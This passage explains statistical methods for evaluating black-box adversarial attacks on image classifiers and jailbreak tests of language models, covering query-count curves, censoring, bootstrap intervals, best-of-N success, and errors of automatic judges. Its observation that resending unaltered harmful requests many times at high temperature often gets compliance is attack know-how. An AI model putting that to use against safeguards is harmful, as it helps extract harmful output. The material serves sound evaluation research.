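The most complete way to report an attack's query use is a curve that shows, for each number of queries q, the share of all attacked images, including failures, that the attack breaks within q queries. In the example, both curves jump to 60% at 200 queries. A's then stays flat, while B's jumps to 100% at 4,000. The attacks are therefore equally good below 4,000 queries, and B is better from there on. A logarithmic scale for q keeps the images that need few queries visible.

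The curve contains most of the summaries in the table. The median is where it reaches 50%, and the success rate is its height at the limit. The mean with failures counted at the limit is the area above the curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i, L) = \int_0^L \big(1-F(q)\big)\,dq$$

Here Tᵢ is the number of queries that image i needs and F(q) is the height of the curve. For A, the area is 200 × 1 + 9,800 × 0.4 = 4,120.

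Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies times until an event, uses the same curve upside down. In a clinical trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their survival times are censored, like the failed runs. Medical statisticians call the area above the success curve the restricted mean survival time.

Their methods are most useful when the runs stop at different limits, for example because a computing job crashed. Suppose 50 of 100 images break within 1,000 queries. A crash then ends 25 of the remaining runs, and 10 of the other 25 images break by 5,000 queries. Dividing 60 successes by 100 images would treat the crashed runs as if they had continued to 5,000 queries without success. The Kaplan–Meier estimator instead multiplies the shares that survive each stage, counting only runs still in progress:

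$$1 - \Big(1-\tfrac{50}{100}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{10}{25}\Big) = 70\%$$

The 70% estimate is correct only if the crash affected hard and easy images alike. If the evaluator stopped the 25 runs because they were making no progress, the estimate is too high. When every run has the same limit, the estimator gives the ordinary success curve.

As with APGD, a single run doesn't give the whole curve for Square Attack, because Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale its schedule of square sizes when they change the limit.

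### Square Attack's averages

Andriushchenko and colleagues report the failure rate next to the mean and median number of queries over successes. For Inception v3, an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, their tables show how misleading the mean would be on its own:

| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean over successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Median over successes | 564 | 385 |
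| Mean over images that all three tested attacks break | 647 | 352 |
| Mean with failures at 10,000 (calculated) | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |

SimBA-DCT appears to need 41% fewer queries than Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed Square Attack, explain that its average is biased because it includes hard images on which the other attacks fail. They therefore recomputed the averages over the images that all three attacks break (Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries). On those images, Square Attack needs 46% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT.

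This comparison is fair for the shared images, but it leaves out at least 35.5% of the images, including at least 28.4% that Square Attack breaks and SimBA-DCT doesn't. In the example with A and B, the same method would give 200 queries for both attacks, so none of B's advantage would show. The set of shared images also depends on which attacks the paper includes. Adding a weak attack that breaks only easy images would probably lower the average for all the others.

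The calculated mean for SimBA-DCT assumes that failed runs use all 10,000 queries, but the attack's success curve levels off early. Each change the attack adds is at right angles to the earlier ones and cannot undo them, so once their total size reaches the perturbation budget, further queries achieve nothing. An attacker could stop there and use far fewer queries on each failed run. A higher query limit would raise the calculated mean without making the attack succeed on more images.

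As with the two versions of SimBA, the query limit can determine which attack performs better. In the ℓ∞ results for Inception v3, the evolutionary attack DFO_d reaches half of its successes within 20 queries, while a related attack, DFO_c, takes 259. At the limit of 10,000 queries, DFO_d fails on 2.3% of images and DFO_c on 0.8%. DFO_d is almost certainly the better choice for an attacker limited to 100 queries, and DFO_c for one limited to 10,000.

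In one of their supplementary comparisons, the mean over successes favours Square Attack. These are targeted attacks on 200 images, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 60,000 queries:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures at 60,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | about 30,200 |
| SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | about 38,100 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | about 33,300 |

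Square Attack has the lowest mean query count over successful attacks but fails most often, and Bandits uses the fewest queries once failures are counted. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the averages cover different numbers of successful images. Judging whether Bandits' lead of about 3,100 queries exceeds sampling error would require the results for each image.

### BlackboxBench and papers from 2026

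*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 29 query-based attacks in a shared code base. Like Andriushchenko and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues report the mean and median query counts over successes alongside the success rate. They also plot success against the number of queries for attacks that read class probabilities.

One way to compare how hard different models are to attack is to divide the mean query count over successful runs by the success rate. This gives 200/0.6 = 333 for A and 1,720 for B, so A still appears to need about a fifth as many queries as B. But the ratio equals total queries per success only if a failed run uses as many queries as an average successful one. A's failed runs use 50 times as many, so the ratio penalises failures far too little.

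Two papers from 2026 count failures at the limit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, attack 500 ImageNet images by drawing thin rectangles on them, and report limits of 5,000 and 10,000 queries side by side. These are their results for ResNet-50 with untargeted attacks:

| Attack (share of the image covered) | Success rate, 5,000 / 10,000 | Mean queries, 5,000 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
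| TPA (1%) | 38.0% / 51.0% | 3,519 / 5,705 |
| IMPACT (2%) | 94.2% / 96.4% | 676 / 1,044 |
| STROKE (2%) | 96.8% / 98.4% | 700 / 796 |

Raising the limit increases TPA's mean by 62%, although the attack and the model are the same. IMPACT's mean is slightly below STROKE's at the lower limit and clearly above it at the higher one. Against VGG-16, STROKE succeeds on every image, and its mean is 176 at both limits.

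The figures in the two columns probably come from separate runs for each limit. If both columns came from the same runs, raising the limit would add 5,000 queries to the total for each image still unbroken at 10,000, and at most 5,000 for each image that breaks between the two limits. TPA's mean would then rise by between 2,450 and 3,100, but it rises by only 2,186.

Tariolle and Yger report success curves, the mean with failures counted at the limit, and the mean over images on which both versions of an attack succeed. Their method makes an untargeted attack commit early to one wrong label. Adding it to a version of Square Attack with a weaker loss function raised success on ResNet-50 from 85% to 98%, but also raised the median over successes from 335 to 756 iterations. They attribute the higher median to survivor bias, because the additional successes are hard images that take many iterations.

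They also argue that counting failed runs at the limit makes their estimated savings conservative. This is right when the older attack fails more often, since its failed runs would have gone past the limit if allowed to continue. When the new attack fails more often, the same method makes it look more efficient than it is.

### Why costs need more images than success rates

If 99 images need 100 queries each and one needs 10,000, the mean is 199 instead of 100. With n images and a limit of L queries per image, one image can change the mean query count by up to L/n, which here is 100 queries, as many as a typical image needs. The same image can change the success rate by at most 1/n, or one percentage point.

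Suppose 1% of all images are as hard as this one. The true mean is then 199 queries and the standard deviation is 985, so the standard error for 100 images is 98.5. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no hard images. The evaluator would then measure a mean of exactly 100 and a standard deviation of zero, with no sign that the mean was too low. Another 26% of samples contain at least two hard images and have a mean of 298 or more. Estimating the mean to within ±10% would take about 9,400 images.

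Real query counts are similarly uneven. In Square Attack's untargeted ℓ∞ results, the mean is between 7 and 31 times the median, depending on the model. On VGG-16, the mean is 31 queries and the median is 1, because the striped pattern that the attack starts from often succeeds without further changes.

The attack's own randomness also affects query counts more than success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with ten seeds on 1,000 MNIST digits against an adversarially trained model. Robust accuracy was 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the mean number of queries was 299 with a standard deviation of 47. Each run's mean is taken over at most about 130 successful attacks, so a few slow ones can change it considerably.

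Zheng and colleagues found that averages were stable across five random subsets of ImageNet, each with 1,000 images, one per class, but they found large differences between single images of the same class. Their result supports using 1,000 images but not 100, where the spread between samples would be about 3.2 times as large.

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the query counts or times, which reduces the influence of hard images. For the 99 easy images and one hard one, it is 105. Hansen and colleagues consider it acceptable for averaging over very different problems. It is useful for describing how many times faster one attack typically is than another, but an attacker who pays for every query needs the ordinary mean.

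### A paired bootstrap for the ratio of two costs

A claim such as "B needs less than half as many queries as A" is about the ratio of two mean costs. The evaluator can estimate its uncertainty by resampling images:

1. For every image, record both attacks' costs, with failures counted at the same limit L.
2. Draw n images at random with replacement from the n tested ones.
3. Add up A's costs and B's costs over the drawn images and divide one total by the other. An image drawn twice counts twice for both attacks.
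4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and sort the ratios.
5. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% interval.

For A and B, the ratio is 4,120/1,720 = 2.40, with an interval from 2.35 to 2.43. Resampling each attack's results separately would discard the pairing and widen the interval to about 1.8 to 3.3.

With the measured ratio r, a formula gives nearly the same answer without resampling:

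$$SE(r) \approx \frac{1}{\bar C_B}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C_{A,i} - r\,C_{B,i})}{n}}$$

C_{A,i} and C_{B,i} are the costs on image i, and C̄_B is B's mean cost. In the example, the standard error is 0.02.

Neither method accounts for the choice of limit. With L = 100,000 instead of 10,000, the ratio would be 23.3. The bootstrap also can't represent hard images that are missing from the sample. If the attack uses 100 queries on each of 100 images, every resample has the same mean and the interval has zero width. A useful warning sign is that a few images account for a large share of the total queries. In the sample with one hard image, that image accounts for half of all queries, so any interval from this sample is unreliable.

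Some papers test differences in query counts or times with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Tariolle and Yger use it, as does *GRAPE* (2026), which tests an optimisation method partly on adversarial attacks. The test is less sensitive to extreme values, but it doesn't compare means. If one attack needs 10 queries fewer than another on 90 images and 5,000 more on the other 10, the test clearly favours the first attack, although that attack needs 491 more queries on average. A paper that claims a lower average query count or time should therefore report the bootstrap interval for the ratio.

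## Applying the same rules to jailbreak tests of language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply anyway. An evaluator tests a jailbreak on a list of harmful requests and reports the share on which it succeeds.

An attack on a request either succeeds or fails, as it does on an image, so the interval formulas, the paired tests and the methods for reporting running time still apply. But jailbreak tests usually have no perturbation budget, so the number of attempts becomes the main limit on the attacker. The model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. There is no true label to check the answer against, so a person or another program has to judge whether the model complied.

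### How many requests the common sets hold

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful requests. For an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, they calculate a 95% interval for the success rate of 41.7% to 58.3%. The last column of this table gives the smallest difference in success rate between two attacks that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting, assuming that their outcomes differ on 20% of requests.

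| Set | Harmful requests | Half-width at 50% | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors, MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 9.8 points | 12.5 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 5.5 points | 7.1 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4.9 points | 6.3 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |

Many papers use only part of a test set, and Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. The reason is again computation, since one widely used attack takes 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small set can reveal a large effect, and cite a paper that convincingly showed very high success rates with 50 requests.

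Small test sets are a bigger problem when two models perform similarly. Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 model refused more harmful requests than its competitors and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues read the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the published graph. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude to 247 (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless requests from XSTest, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude to 222 (p ≈ 0.12). Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public sets alone can't support both parts of the claim, though they think OpenAI's larger internal sets support it well.

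Their test treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same requests. With an exact McNemar test, a lead of ten requests is significant if the models disagree on at most 20 of the 250. The totals are consistent with between 10 and 46 disagreements, so the published results don't show whether the second half of the claim is true.

Details of the software can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on 100 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B and varied the number format, the filter on the attack's text and the template that wraps the user's message. Success ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered it to 47%. Sampling error may explain some of the smaller gaps, but not the drop to 47%.

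### Requests that resemble one another

The intervals also assume a random sample, and nobody has a list of all harmful requests to draw from. People write the requests for a test set or generate them with a model, often by filling in templates, and the set may not represent any defined population.

Some of the requests aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. The paper that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models in the "political activities" category. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with only one of the ten requests in that category would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and complying with the other two clearly wouldn't break it. The high success rates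 are therefore weak evidence about the models' safety, because answering most of these requests isn't clearly a failure.

Requests that resemble one another also carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose a set of n requests consists of groups of m similar ones, and let ρ be the correlation between two outcomes in the same group. If each outcome has variance σ², the total for one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent requests would give. The effective sample size is therefore

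$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this correction to safety benchmarks. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) With groups of 25 requests and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would give about as much information as 153 independent ones, or 29% of the nominal sample. At a 50% success rate, the half-width of the confidence interval would grow from 4.3 to 7.9 percentage points. The group size and the correlation are illustrative, not measured. An evaluator who knows which requests share a template can avoid guessing these two values by using a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

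Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble the requests of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

### One attempt and many attempts

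Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the rates are valid measurements of those quantities. A larger sample cannot fix a violation of the first condition, which they compare to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one.

Their main example is a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one, against the same model. The older method got one response per request, while the new one got 392, and a scoring program picked the most promising for the final judgement. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 independent ones is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

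Even 100 attempts make a large difference:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts may therefore be as strong as one that succeeds 63% of the time within 100 attempts. But, as with restarts of image attacks, this formula converts one rate into the other only if every request has the same 1% chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct and two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its next word. One of the things they varied was the temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature.

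Raising the temperature can change how the chances of success are distributed across requests without changing the average. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 succeed 80% of the time and the 80 succeed 5% of the time. Both settings have a one-attempt success rate of 20%. With 49 attempts per request, the low temperature still gives 20%, but the higher one gives 93.5% because most of the 80 hard requests succeed at least once.

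This makes plain repetition a strong baseline. For the 160 requests described above, the original paper reported 31% success against the smaller Llama 2 model with one unaltered attempt per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original paper scored 88% with about 50 attempts. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but most of the other methods scored below 60%. A paper that reports success over many attempts should therefore show that its attack beats the unaltered request with the same number of attempts.

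### Predicting success after many attempts

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to estimate the result from far fewer attempts. They assume that each request i has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θᵢ, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N independent attempts is the average of (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ. For large N, this is approximately

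$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The evaluator makes n attempts on every request, counts the successes for each, and finds the α and β that make these counts most likely. Let S_n be the measured share of requests broken within n attempts. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the one for n removes the unknown constant and gives the prediction:

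$$\hat S_N = 1 - (1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

For example, if 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α̂ is 0.4, about 12% should remain after 1,000.

Putting each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ underestimates the risk, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, however large N is.

Feng and colleagues tested their estimator on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. Its largest error across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was about six points. In three of the combinations, the true rate was above 99%, which made prediction easy. Without those three, the estimator's mean error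 is 2.1 points, still below the simple formula's 15.6.

They also found that the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks, just as the query limit can for image attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

The estimator has limits that the small average error doesn't reveal:

- Under a beta distribution, every request breaks eventually. If the model never complies with some requests, predictions far beyond the tested range will be too high.
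- The main test extrapolates by a factor of ten, from 100 attempts to 1,000. It gives no direct evidence about a million attempts.
- The attempts must be independent, so the method doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each refusal.
- The proposed confidence interval covers the uncertainty in α but treats S_n as exact. For new requests of the same kind, a rate of 70% on 159 requests already has a standard error of 3.6 points.

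The fitted values also apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests they were fitted on. The same automatic judges supplied the "true" rates at 1,000 attempts, so the test measures how well the method predicts a judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

### What a test without failures can prove

Developers often want to show that a model almost never complies with some kind of request. The zero-success bound applies here with the roles reversed. If the model gives no harmful response to 520 independent requests, its harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur asks how much such a result should change a reader's belief.

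She compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. The likelihood ratio of a test with no failures is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

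requests. These are Kaur's results for r = 0.5, meaning that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of no failure in 520 requests | Requests to halve the odds | Requests to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A clean result on AdvBench is thus good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. If testers can run at most 100,000 requests, no clean result can halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare failures developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

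Her audit of eight published test suites, with 250 to 2,100 items each, covers the harder task of detecting that one model's harm rate is half of another's. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detection ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% across the suites and is 22.6% for AdvBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 requests per model with separate samples. A paired test would take about 1,350 in the best case, where the safer model fails only on requests that the other model also fails, but most of the suites contain fewer than that.

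The audit is a calculation that uses only the number of items in each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed. Not all the suites measure harm. One tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these limits and says the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The audit is useful for planning, but it can't rank the suites by quality.

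The unit of counting has to match the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 documentation, which reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to a user who gets one response, can't be calculated because the documentation doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

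If a human expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A failed campaign is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and probably failed against a safe one. If the chance of success is 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, but if both chances are 90%, it leaves the odds unchanged. To estimate the chance of success against an unsafe model, the evaluator can run the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness, which serves the same purpose as planting an adversarial example in an image test.

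### When the judge is wrong

In most jailbreak tests, another language model reads the responses and decides which ones count as successes. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the measured rate is on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

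Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes for the second. Testing more requests would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain.

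The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In published results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a judge based on fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when scored by a judge based on ChatGPT. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between them varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for some attacks. In the comparison of o1 and Claude on StrongREJECT, human judgements rated o1 92% safe and Claude 90% safe, which was 4.5 and 11.1 points higher than the automatic judge's ratings. With the human judgements, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.38.

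Repeated attempts make a false positive much more likely, just as they multiply the chance errors of a randomised image defence. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will have a measured success rate of about 63% after 100 attempts.

#### A human audit of automatic judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automatic judges against 6,642 human labels. The responses came from five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Changing one judge's threshold for calling a response harmful hardly helped. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

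The audit then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate fell to last place. That attack tries many variations of each request, so it has many chances to produce a false positive.

People labelled only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT's, had already flagged as harmful. The audit therefore left out nearly all the plain refusals, and its results don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. A judge that correctly recognises 900 plain refusals and guesses on 100 difficult responses would be about 95% accurate overall but about 50% accurate on the difficult ones. So the high agreement in earlier validation studies and the near-chance accuracy in this audit can both be correct. The difficult responses still matter most when an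 attack generates thousands of responses and needs only one flagged response to count as successful.

Because of this selection, the audit also can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT's judge missed, and multiplying by precision ignores them. Multiplying by precision also assumes, in effect, that each successful request has only one flagged response. If 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, a request with five flagged responses has a 71% chance that at least one is really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

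Some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another, and it describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total when they are 22%. The labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so some disagreements may come from different definitions of harm. None of the four models is commercial, so the size of the problem could differ for commercial models.

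As a remedy, the paper offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy is 70%. But these requests were chosen because the judges were accurate on them, as measured against the same labels used to compute the 70%, so part of the gain may be luck. Using only this subset also changes what the score measures, as keeping only confidently classified images does.

#### Correcting the measured rate

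If the judge's error rates are known for the attack and model in question, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The division also enlarges the sampling error. With TPR = 90% and FPR = 30%, a standard error of 2.5 points becomes 4.2, before counting any uncertainty in the two rates. If a judge does no better than chance, TPR and FPR are equal and no correction is possible.

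Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. This is enough to expose a badly failing judge but not to measure a bias of a few points. For one-attempt rates, human labels are better used in the difference estimator described earlier, with the judge in place of the logit margin and people labelling a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses. If the human and automatic verdicts disagree on 10% of responses, 200 labels give the correction a standard error of at most 2.2 points. For many-attempt rates, people can read the flagged responses to each request until they confirm one as harmful. This removes false successes but doesn't find real ones that the judge missed.
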